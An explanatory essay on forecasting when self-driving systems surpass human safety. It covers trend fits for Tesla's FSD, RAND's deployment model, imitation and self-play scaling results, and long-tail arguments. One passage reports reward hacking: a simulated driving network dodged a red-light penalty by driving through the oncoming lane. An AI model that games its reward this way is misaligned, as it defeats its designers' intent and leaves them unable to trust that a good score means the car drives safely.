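Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision work until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a similar experience in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He said that each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla gained perhaps two or three in five years.

Each nine divides the failure rate by ten, so the claim amounts to *f* = *f*₀ × 10^(−*w*), where *w* is the work done, measured in units of one nine. This is exponential decline again, with effort in place of time. People often quote the nines as a warning, since a system that looks almost finished may still need most of the work. But the rule is optimistic about passing the human level, because it implies that the failure rate never levels off and that going from human performance to ten times better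 takes no more work than the previous tenfold gain did.

Under a power law with *b* equal to a half, however, each nine takes 100 times as many miles as the one before. The system in the example would go from 16 failures to 1.6 after 100 million miles, and to 0.16 after 10 billion. The two rules are compatible if "work" means years of engineering and the fleet or simulator can supply 100 times as much experience for each nine without extra effort. Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression, and he offered no measurements, so it is weak evidence for forecasting how a particular system will improve.

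### Two measured trends for Tesla

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates the length of drive that FSD has a 50% chance of finishing without a disengagement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took the average distance between disengagements for each version from the community tracker. It dropped versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance into driving time at 30 and 60 miles an hour. It then multiplied that time by ln 2, about 0.69, to get the estimate.

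That length doubled about every 20 months. For mathematics and software tasks, METR found a doubling every 2 to 6 months. It saw no clear slowing in any field, including driving. METR notes that owners may switch FSD on only where they expect it to drive well. It also notes that Waymo was probably far ahead but doesn't publish the data needed to plot it.

Roth used critical disengagements from the same tracker and found faster progress, with miles per critical disengagement doubling every 0.97 years. The fit uses six points: 128 miles for version 10, 208 for version 11, 209 for version 12, 395 for version 13, 1,051 for one build of version 14, and 1,950 for version 14 overall in June 2026. Roth gives recent points more weight, so the last two, both from version 14, have about three quarters of the total weight.

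If extended forward, this line reaches 48,000 miles in about 2031. Roth takes 48,000 miles as the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. At METR's slower pace, the same gap, a factor of almost 25, would close in early 2034. The uncertainty is larger than the difference between these dates, because by 2032 the upper end of Roth's own 90% prediction interval is about a hundred times its lower end.

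Actual progress was also less steady than the fitted line suggests. Version 12, in which Tesla moved to an end-to-end network, did no better on this measure than version 11, and an analyst who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that improvement had leveled off. The target of 48,000 miles is also based on Waymo's old disengagement rate rather than a human crash rate, so reaching it wouldn't show whether FSD had passed the average driver.

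### What became of earlier forecasts

Brooks reproduces a list of Musk's predictions for Tesla. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he promised a car that would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019 he expected a million Teslas that needed no human attention by the following year. None of these predictions came true on time, and Tesla's latest date is still about a year away.

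Each of those dates was one or two years away when Musk gave it. If a failure rate is falling along a steady curve towards a fixed target, the remaining wait should shrink as the years pass. The missed dates are good evidence that a developer's feeling of being nearly finished has little predictive value. They don't refute curve fitting as a method, because Musk published no curve with them.

Chris Urmson's record is harder to score. He led Google's car project, later ran the self-driving company Aurora, and once hoped that his son would not need a driving licence by 2020. By 2019 he was saying that driverless cars would join the traffic gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as an estimate for Level 5, which means driving anywhere without a human driver. A reader replied with longer quotations, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and a phase-in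 over the 30 to 50 years after that.

The small-scale services arrived in time. Waymo was running driverless taxis in 2024 and had opened them to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). In another of the reader's quotations, Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. That was much too high, since Roth puts Waymo's fleet in 2026 at about 3,000. Nobody can check the longer forecast before 2049.

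Brooks correctly predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have no taxis running without a safety driver at the end of 2020. Of these forecasts, the ones about driving anywhere failed, while Urmson's forecast about limited areas came true. Brooks and the reader disagreed partly about which kind Urmson had meant. Readers can disagree about whether a forecast came true if it doesn't name an operating domain.

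### Kalra and Groves on improvement after release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, asked in 2017 whether regulators should allow automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people or wait until they are nearly perfect. The answer turns on what happens to the curve after the crossing. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model they used. In simplified form, road deaths in year *t* are

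deaths = *M* × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*]

where *M* is the total miles driven, *s* the share driven by automated cars, and *h* and *a* the deaths per mile for human drivers and automated cars. All four can change from year to year. The user chooses how, and also chooses whether older cars can receive the latest software. The model does not predict how fast the cars improve.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios,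 and in the short run in most.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on continued improvement. If the cars in the first scenario stayed 10% safer permanently, they would prevent one in ten deaths on the miles they took over, instead of the nine in ten that the scenario assumes from 2035. The total would then be roughly 120,000 lives saved, about a ninth of the published figure.

Early release would still save more lives than waiting even if progress stopped at 10%, because a regulator who insisted on near perfection would never approve the cars. But the case for early release depends on the cars actually being 10% safer, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish that before wide use.

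The ranking also depends on a belief about how cars learn. *The Enemy of Good*, the full report by Kalra and Groves, found that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but called that condition implausible. Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, quotes Groves as saying that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment", and Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association as calling the analysis "deeply speculative". Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of December 2025, wrote that RAND's case for rapid adoption depends on a "posited future situation", and raised the ethics of shifting risk between present and future road users. Kalra also mentioned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and its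 learning. Cruise's closure shows that this can happen to a single company.

Waymo's experience since then counts against the view that large gains need wide deployment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* cites Waymo's figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over more than 220 million driverless miles. Those miles, driven over several years, are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in one year. Waymo reached that figure in selected cities, with a fleet far smaller than the one in RAND's early-release scenario.

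## Finding out what the training rewards

A curve fitted to past results cannot reveal a floor until the system gets close to it, but the training goal can give an earlier warning. Imitation learning trains a system to copy human drivers, which violates the three-step argument's assumption that nothing in the process refers to the human level.

### Imitation learning and its loss

Imitation learning starts from recordings of people driving. At each moment in a recording, the network receives a description of the scene and assigns a probability to every action the driver might take next. The loss is a number that measures how poorly these probabilities fit what the driver did, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

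loss = average of −ln *p*(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the scene, *a* is the action the driver took, and *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network assigned to that action.

Suppose that 70% of drivers brake at a certain yellow light and 30% drive on. A network that gives these actions probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A network that gives braking a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39, even if braking is always safer, because the loss has no term for crashes. The loss is lowest when the network exactly copies the human mixture of good and bad choices, and the 0.61 that remains comes from the drivers' unpredictability.

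So the goal of imitation is to drive as well as the people in the recordings, who may be better or worse than the average driver.

### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how this loss falls as training grows. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles, excluding all miles driven by the software. Each training example showed the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users over five seconds, and the network had to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers, on seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

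The best loss at each budget fell roughly as a power law of computing power. But the points curved away from a pure power law, and adding a constant floor gave a much better fit.

The constant could reflect the unpredictability of human driving, like the 0.61 at the yellow light. The researchers mainly suspect more ordinary causes: too little data, overlap between training examples, and a coarse description of each scene. They could not tell which was responsible. A developer can fix the ordinary causes, but more data won't make people more predictable. The constant limits how far prediction error can fall, not how far crashes can. A network that reached it would drive about as well as Waymo's safety drivers, who are trained for the job and probably crash less than the average person.

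The study also found that, with the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more examples. The researchers think this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many recordings to cover the less common manoeuvres. Some of this data can come from other vehicles that the car observes, with ten observed miles worth two or three driven by a safety driver. But those vehicles have ordinary drivers, so learning from them moves the standard of driving that the system copies back towards the average.

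Baniodeh and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test. They adapted the models to follow a route and put them in 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, a model produced 128 possible plans, and the software chose one that was close to the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress. Failures fell as computing power rose. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had.

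Two of these three conditions compare the car with the person. Suppose the safety driver passed a row of parked cars at 30 miles an hour, and a model slows to 15 because a child might step out. The test records a failure if the car ends up well behind where the driver was. A perfect score means keeping the human's pace without a collision, which the human driver had presumably already done. The test can show a model improving until it matches the recorded drivers, but not surpassing them. A simulated failure rate from a developer is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure.

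### More data for an end-to-end network

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA studied a network that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. They trained it to imitate human drivers, using sets of recordings that doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192. Their main measure was the distance between the end of the predicted path and the place the human driver had reached. This distance averaged 0.936 metres after training on 4,096 hours and 0.912 metres after 8,192.

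A power law with a floor fitted the overall results best. It implied that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% reduction about 29,000, and a 5% reduction about 273,000. The curve levels off less than 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so even unlimited data would hardly help this network. But a larger network matched the 8,192-hour error with only about 3,000 hours of driving. Some of the limit evidently came from the network's size, which a developer can change.

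The results were more discouraging when Naumann and colleagues had the models drive in a simulator, on two stretches of highway with very little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The distance a car covered before leaving the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about a kilometre, even though prediction error kept falling as the data grew another 32-fold. The researchers partly attributed this to a known weakness of imitation. A small steering error takes the car to a position the recorded drivers were never in, so the network has no examples of how to recover, and the next error is larger.

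Waymo's models did improve in closed-loop tests, but they received a tidy description of the scene, while NVIDIA's network had to interpret artificial images without any memory of the previous seconds. NVIDIA's researchers deliberately chose a simple design, so the one-kilometre figure doesn't show what commercial systems can do. The result still shows that a developer's falling prediction error is poor evidence of safer driving unless closed-loop results improve too.

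### How an imitator can beat the average driver

Chess is the clearest case of imitators outperforming the people they copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess between players rated below a cutoff. The networks saw the moves as text, without a board or the rules. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, and so did the one trained on players up to 1300. A third network, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

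The improvement came from how the program chose moves. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the network predicts a person would. Near zero, it always plays the most likely move. The program beat the human players only at the low setting, because choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. If nine players in ten see a threat and the tenth blunders, the program plays the move the nine would choose. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a small number of positions.

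The vote works only if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger group's moves varied less, and they think this is why the third network failed. Random slips explain the gap between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. The researchers say that the method removes errors and that they have no evidence it produces new ideas.

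In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the condition with artificial experts. Each expert knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest in its own way. A network trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote does not remove. Even then, an imitator can do better than any one teacher if people supply more data about what they know well. For example, it might learn to drive on snow mainly from people who often drive on snow.

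Drivers make both individual mistakes and shared ones. They look away from the road at different moments, so a network that always takes the most common action will usually act like a driver who was paying attention. But if 60% of drivers follow too closely on a certain freeway, the network will follow too closely there every time.

Developers can also leave out bad demonstrations. Suppose a tenth of drivers, who cover a tenth of the miles, have half the crashes. The other drivers then crash at 56% (0.5/0.9) of the average rate per mile, so a perfect copy of them would crash 44% less often than average. Waymo's use of safety drivers is a filter of this kind.

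Learning by imitation can limit how much a driving system gains from better sensors. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and audio sensors as well as cameras, according to a talk description from the Embedded Vision Summit. Suppose lidar detects a pedestrian on a dark road at 100 metres, but the human driver notices and brakes only at 40. The recording shows the driver braking at 40 metres, so the loss rewards braking at that distance. The network might still brake earlier, because drivers in daytime recordings brake at 100 metres for a pedestrian who looks the same to the lidar. A developer has to test whether it does.

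A computer's attention never lapses, but the recordings it learns from include human drivers' lapses. Because these are hard to predict from the scene, sampling at a low temperature should remove most of the late reactions they cause, as it removes blunders in chess.

These advantages make it plausible that a good imitator would do better than the average driver, but they offer much less support for a tenfold gain. In the earlier invented example, removing every drunk, drowsy and badly distracted mile lowered the human crash rate from 4 per million miles to about 2.8. An imitator that copied the remaining driving perfectly would have a crash rate about 30% below average. Filtering and better sensors could add to that, but the gains shrink as the remaining demonstrations become more alike.

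### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning rewards results, regardless of what a person would have done. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for reaching the destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. In principle, that total can keep rising after the system has passed every human driver.

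The reward sets a level of acceptable risk. Suppose a car is stuck at a busy junction and can arrive only by forcing its way through a gap, with a probability *q* of a crash that ends the trip. The reward is 1 for arriving, −0.75 for crashing and 0 for staying put. The expected reward for going is therefore (1 − *q*) − 0.75*q*, or 1 − 1.75*q*, so going scores better whenever *q* is below 57%. If the crash penalty were 1,000 instead of 0.75, going would score better only when *q* was below about one in a thousand. Someone judging a system therefore needs to know the size of the penalties as well as what they are for.

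A system that learns from its own crashes needs a simulator. In self-play, one network controls many of the simulated road users, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the network improves. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the situations get harder without anyone designing them.

The largest published demonstration used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network with six million parameters without any recordings of human driving. The simulator ran 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each based on an altered version of one of eight artificial maps and holding up to 150 road users. Every road user started at a random place and had to reach random destinations. The rewards covered arriving, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop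 signs, and driving smoothly.

Each road user had its own random weights for these rewards, and the others could not see those weights. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network therefore had to cope with other drivers without knowing their intentions. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

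The network beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests without training on any of them. In one test of 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the network had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that only five were both its fault and avoidable. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scene began with a collision already in progress, typically with a pedestrian. At this level of performance, flaws in the test outnumber the system's errors, so the test can no longer measure improvement.

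In long simulated drives the system averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a human figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. A fair comparison should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which lowers the human figure to roughly 490,000. The simulated figure is about six times higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers reduced the random disturbances for the long drives and set every road user to put safety first. In effect, the system shared the road with careful copies of itself. The researchers say that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers such a system to a real car.

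In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tried to build on the method, training networks in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their networks scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard test, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less simulated experience, which may explain much of the difference.

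Some of the failures came more from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. The network sometimes went round the line through the oncoming lane and crossed the junction without a penalty. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. A designer can close that gap after noticing it. Giving way is harder to specify, and Sisask and colleagues had not found a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded at a stop line.

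They also set up 63 scenes in which a car on a side road met one on the main road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The simulated cars avoided one another by following their own convention, which could be dangerous around a human driver who expects the legal one.

### Learning a new city without demonstrations

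Wang and colleagues combined imitation with self-play. They first trained a network on recordings from Boston, then tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of them. The researchers then built a simulator from a map of Singapore and basic facts such as speed limits, and trained the network further in it by self-play. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version they tested. Training by imitation on 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore gave 55%.

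During self-play, the training goal included a penalty for departing from the original imitator:

goal = expected reward − *λ* × *D*

where *D* measures how far the network's action probabilities have moved from those of the Boston network, and *λ* was 0.08. The penalty pulls the network towards human driving but does not cap it, since the network can depart from the human example whenever the reward is large enough. Without the human starting point and the penalty, self-play reached its destinations almost every time but moved less like a person.

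Researchers disagree about how strongly training should pull a driving system towards human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained purely to maximise reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* objects that imitation terms stop a system from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. Both concerns are reasonable. For cars that share the road with people, some pull towards human habits is probably worth the limit on exploration, as long as it is weak where those habits are dangerous.

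When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own routes using the simulator's limited set of movements, only 88% reached the destination, so the system's 94% is not evidence that it drives better than humans. Collisions fell from 3.9% of scenes to 0.7%, but each scene lasted nine seconds, so at that rate a car would still collide about once every 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues present the method as an efficient way to adapt a system to a new city and don't claim that the result is ready for the road.

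### What depends on the simulator

Reinforcement learning in a simulator reduces the failures that occur there. Real failures that the simulator does not reproduce continue at the same rate, which limits how much this training can improve driving on the road. Developers can reduce these failures too by using real driving data to correct the simulator, so a system's progress on the road depends on how quickly they make those corrections.

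The simulator has to get several things right, including perception. GIGAFLOW's network received the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise added and some objects hidden, whereas a real car has to work these out from sensor data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play directly from simulated images, which partly closes this gap.

The car's physical behaviour matters too. The Tartu networks made no meaningful progress in a second simulator until the researchers randomly varied steering and acceleration during training.

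The simulator also needs enough different roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often self-play drivers caused a collision in test scenes where a simple formula controlled the other cars. The rate was 43% after training on 10 maps, 29% after 100 and 6% after 1,000. It was 3.2% after 10,000 and 3.8% after 50,000, a difference within the margin of error, so the gains from adding maps had levelled off on this measure. Adding half an hour of human driving to the training on 100 maps cut the rate from 29% to 17%.

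Other people may be the hardest thing to simulate. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one version of its system by self-play with up to ten other cars and another by controlling a single car in mixed simulated traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Self-play can make simulated traffic more skilful without making it more like human traffic.

Waymo and other companies already depend on simulation for training. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its use of self-play in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Outsiders have little information about how realistic these simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on comparing how its system drives in simulation and on real roads. Other companies share no similar measurement. Even a score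 that high may be weak evidence that the simulator is realistic in the few seconds before a crash, because those seconds are a tiny part of all driving.

### Go, and what driving lacks

The game of Go is the best precedent for a learned system improving past the human level. The original AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned first from the moves of human experts and then from self-play. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the same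 method then worked for chess and shogi.

This is strong evidence for the second premise of the three-step argument, at least under reinforcement learning. Play kept improving past the human level, and learning from human moves turned out to be unnecessary. But Go has two features that driving lacks.

First, Go has exact rules, so a simulated game is a real game, and everything a program learns in practice still holds in a match. No simulator reproduces a road this exactly. The rules of driving are also partly conventions, which self-play cannot discover from rewards for arriving safely. Simulated cars could all arrive safely whether they all drove on the left or all drove on the right. When Wang and colleagues tested a network trained in Singapore on a road in Boston, one of its cars kept left and hit another head-on.

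Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play cannot lose to any opponent, however strange, so a Go program does not need to share conventions with its opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from zero-sum games. On a road, drivers can all gain or lose together, and the best action often depends on what the other driver expects.

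Second, every game of Go ends with a winner, which a computer can identify instantly and with certainty. Driving has to be scored on safety, progress, comfort and legality, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Even the standard tests conflict. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while another ignores red lights, rewards progress and penalises hard braking. Developers can choose weights, but the simulated score still only estimates how the car will do on the road. The most important score is the real crash rate, and each new version of the software has to drive a great many miles before anyone can measure it.

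## Allowing for rare situations

Engineers can fix only the failures they find. Common failures turn up quickly, but a situation that arises once in a billion miles may never come up in testing. Enough such situations can keep a system's failure rate high even while engineers fix every failure they see. This is the most serious objection to the three-step argument, because it applies even to a development pipeline that works without error.

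### Finding and fixing one situation at a time

Suppose that situation *i* arises at a rate of *r*ᵢ per mile, that the system fails when it first arises, and that engineers then fix it for good. The chance that it has not yet arisen after *n* miles is exp(−*r*ᵢ*n*), so the expected failure rate is

failure rate = Σ *r*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ*n*)

Each situation contributes its full rate until it first appears, and nothing afterwards.

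Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, used two invented cases to show how much depends on the number of situations. In both of the cases that Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, describes, the system starts at one failure per million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The formula gives these results:

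| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind arises | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Average appearances of each kind in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that engineers find and fix | Practically all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Miles per failure after testing | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of rare situation, the engineers fix ten times as many problems, but the system improves by only 1%. Halving its failure rate would take 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in early 2026. Even the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers had driven with FSD by May 2026 would cut the rate by less than 10%.

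In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. He left open whether real roads have such a tail. His 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the two cases show only what would follow from each kind of tail.

Real situations also vary in how often they arise. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed essentially the same formula for a program that memorises its examples. Under Zipf's law, the *i*-th most common situation arises at a rate proportional to 1/*i*^*β*. If the rates follow this law with *β* greater than 1, the failure rate falls as a power law, *n*^(−*b*), where *b* = (*β* − 1)/*β*. If *β* is 2, *b* is a half, as in the earlier curve-fitting example. If *β* is 1.1, which gives a much heavier tail, *b*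 is only 0.09.

The curve flattens because the system stops failing in common situations first. After *n* miles, most of the remaining failures come from situations that arise about once in *n* miles or less often. The system encounters only some of those in the next *n* miles, and the ones it doesn't encounter are rarer still.

This power law keeps falling towards zero, so a long tail doesn't create a strict floor in Hutter's model. With a heavy enough tail, though, the decline is so slow that it is practically the same as a floor. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but thinks it captures a real reason for slow improvement. It overstates the pipeline's progress by assuming that every fix works and does no harm, but understates it by assuming that each fix helps with only one situation.

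### Why fixing one rare problem may not help with the next

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, defends that last assumption in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* His first example is a fire insurer that has a $5 million month of claims about once a year and a $25 million month about once a decade. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent others like it. But big fires tend to have different causes from small ones, so preventing the once-a-year fires does little to prevent the once-a-century ones. The insurer can eliminate 95% of fires and still go broke, and it no longer has the smaller fires that would have served as warnings.

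Wentworth says the insurer's expected loss is infinite, but the frequencies in the example imply average claims of about $3 million a month. A commenter also pointed out that an insurer's liability is limited. Wentworth replied that the size of the worst event is usually bounded, and that long tails are hard mainly because there are so many unrelated rare events.

That is the version of the argument that applies to cars. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem, Wentworth counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can arise. (Counting each set of six once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one by one.) If 30% of failures come from such interactions, he says, engineers could spend millions of hours on them without noticeably reducing their number.

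Koopman gives an example of such a combination in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian waiting to cross rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a similar pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any adequate training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

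Wentworth's argument is weaker on how often these failures happen. As one commenter wrote, a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". If they make up 30% of all failures, the figure Wentworth uses, engineers who fixed everything else would cut the failure rate by 70%. A system that started at 12 crashes per million miles would end at 3.6, which is better than the illustrative human benchmark of 4, but one that started at 20 would end at 6. Wentworth could be right that fixing problems as they arise will never bring failures close to zero, and the commenter could also be right that it might still produce a superhuman driver.

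### Why a network may need to see a rare case many times

In Koopman's cases, one sighting is assumed to be enough for a fix. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that a network may need far more. Amnon Shashua is chief executive and Shai Shalev-Shwartz chief technology officer of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Mobileye sells a rival design, in which end-to-end networks are components of a larger system, so it gains if customers doubt that one network and more data will be enough. That is a good reason to check the argument closely.

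In their construction, 90% of the training examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Each recording shows only one of the two, at random. The other 10% are rare types with one correct answer each. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which means that after each example the training program moves the network's adjustable numbers slightly towards the recorded answer. The derivation has four steps:

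1. **Signal.** A rare type that makes up a share *p* of the examples appears about *pT* times in *T* examples. Each appearance moves the network in the same useful direction, so the total useful movement is proportional to *pT*.
2. **Noise.** The common examples keep moving the network even after it has learned that both answers are equally likely, because each recording shows only one of them. These movements cancel on average, but like random steps left and right they leave a typical displacement proportional to √*T*. If the inputs have *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of each movement affects the rare type, so the noise is about √(*T*/*d*).
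3. **Examples needed.** Signal divided by noise is *pT*/√(*T*/*d*), or *p*√(*Td*). To learn the rare type reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, so *T* must be at least of order 1/(*d* × *p*²).
4. **Effect of the tail.** Suppose the rare types follow Zipf's law with exponent *β*. Once the network has learned the *i* most common, the remaining error *ε* is the combined share of the rest, which is proportional to *i*^(1−*β*). The next type to learn therefore has a share *p* proportional to *ε*^(*β*/(*β*−1)). Putting this into the third step gives *T* of order 1/(*d* × *ε*^(2*β*/(*β*−1))).

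The third step implies that the network must see rarer types of situation more times, with more examples between sightings. If *d* is 1,000, a type that appears once in a million examples needs about a billion examples, which include it about 1,000 times. A type ten times rarer needs 100 billion examples, which include it about 10,000 times.

The fourth step implies that the error falls as *T*^(−(*β*−1)/(2*β*)). The exponent is 0.25 when *β* is 2 and only 0.1 when *β* is 1.25, so a heavier tail means slower learning. These exponents are half of Hutter's for the same tails. When *β* is 2, halving the error takes 4 times as much data in Hutter's model and 16 times as much in this one.

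Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this an "information-theoretic" limit, which overstates the result, because the derivation concerns one training method. Hutter also considered random labels and found that the Zipf exponent stayed the same for a learner that stores each situation separately. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed gradient descent without sampling noise on a simple model of text. When *β* was above 1, they got Hutter's exponent, which is twice Mobileye's.

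Kunstner and Bach also studied sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, a widely used training method. It did much better than gradient descent on the very heavy tail found in ordinary text, where *β* is about 1, but worse on lighter tails. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) explains why such a method can help. In a simplified case, gradient descent learns each category at a speed that depends on how common it is, while sign descent learns them all at the same speed. Neither paper is about driving, but together they suggest that how much rarity slows learning depends partly on the developer's choice of training method.

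Developers can also make rare types more common in the training data by searching old recordings for rare scenes or generating new ones. Because *T* depends on 1/*p*², making a rare type ten times as common cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 100, so this can work much better than just adding more ordinary driving.

### Checking the exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the theory with a number from language models. They write that under the "Chinchilla law", named after a DeepMind model, error falls as *T*^(−*α*), where *T* is the amount of data and *α* is below 0.1. If *α* were 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

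The Chinchilla paper has a different exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. The exponent for data is 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated 0.366.

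The figure below 0.1 probably comes from an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.095 using a formula with no constant term. Without that term, the unpredictable part of text is counted as error that more data should remove, which makes each addition of data seem to achieve less.

The next table shows how many times more data each improvement would need if a system's failure rate followed these exponents.

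| Reduction in failures | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.28 | Exponent 0.366 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (from 12 to 4) | 59,000 | 51 | 20 |
| 10 times (from 4 to 0.4) | 10 billion | 3,700 | 540 |
| 100 times | 10²⁰ | 14 million | 290,000 |

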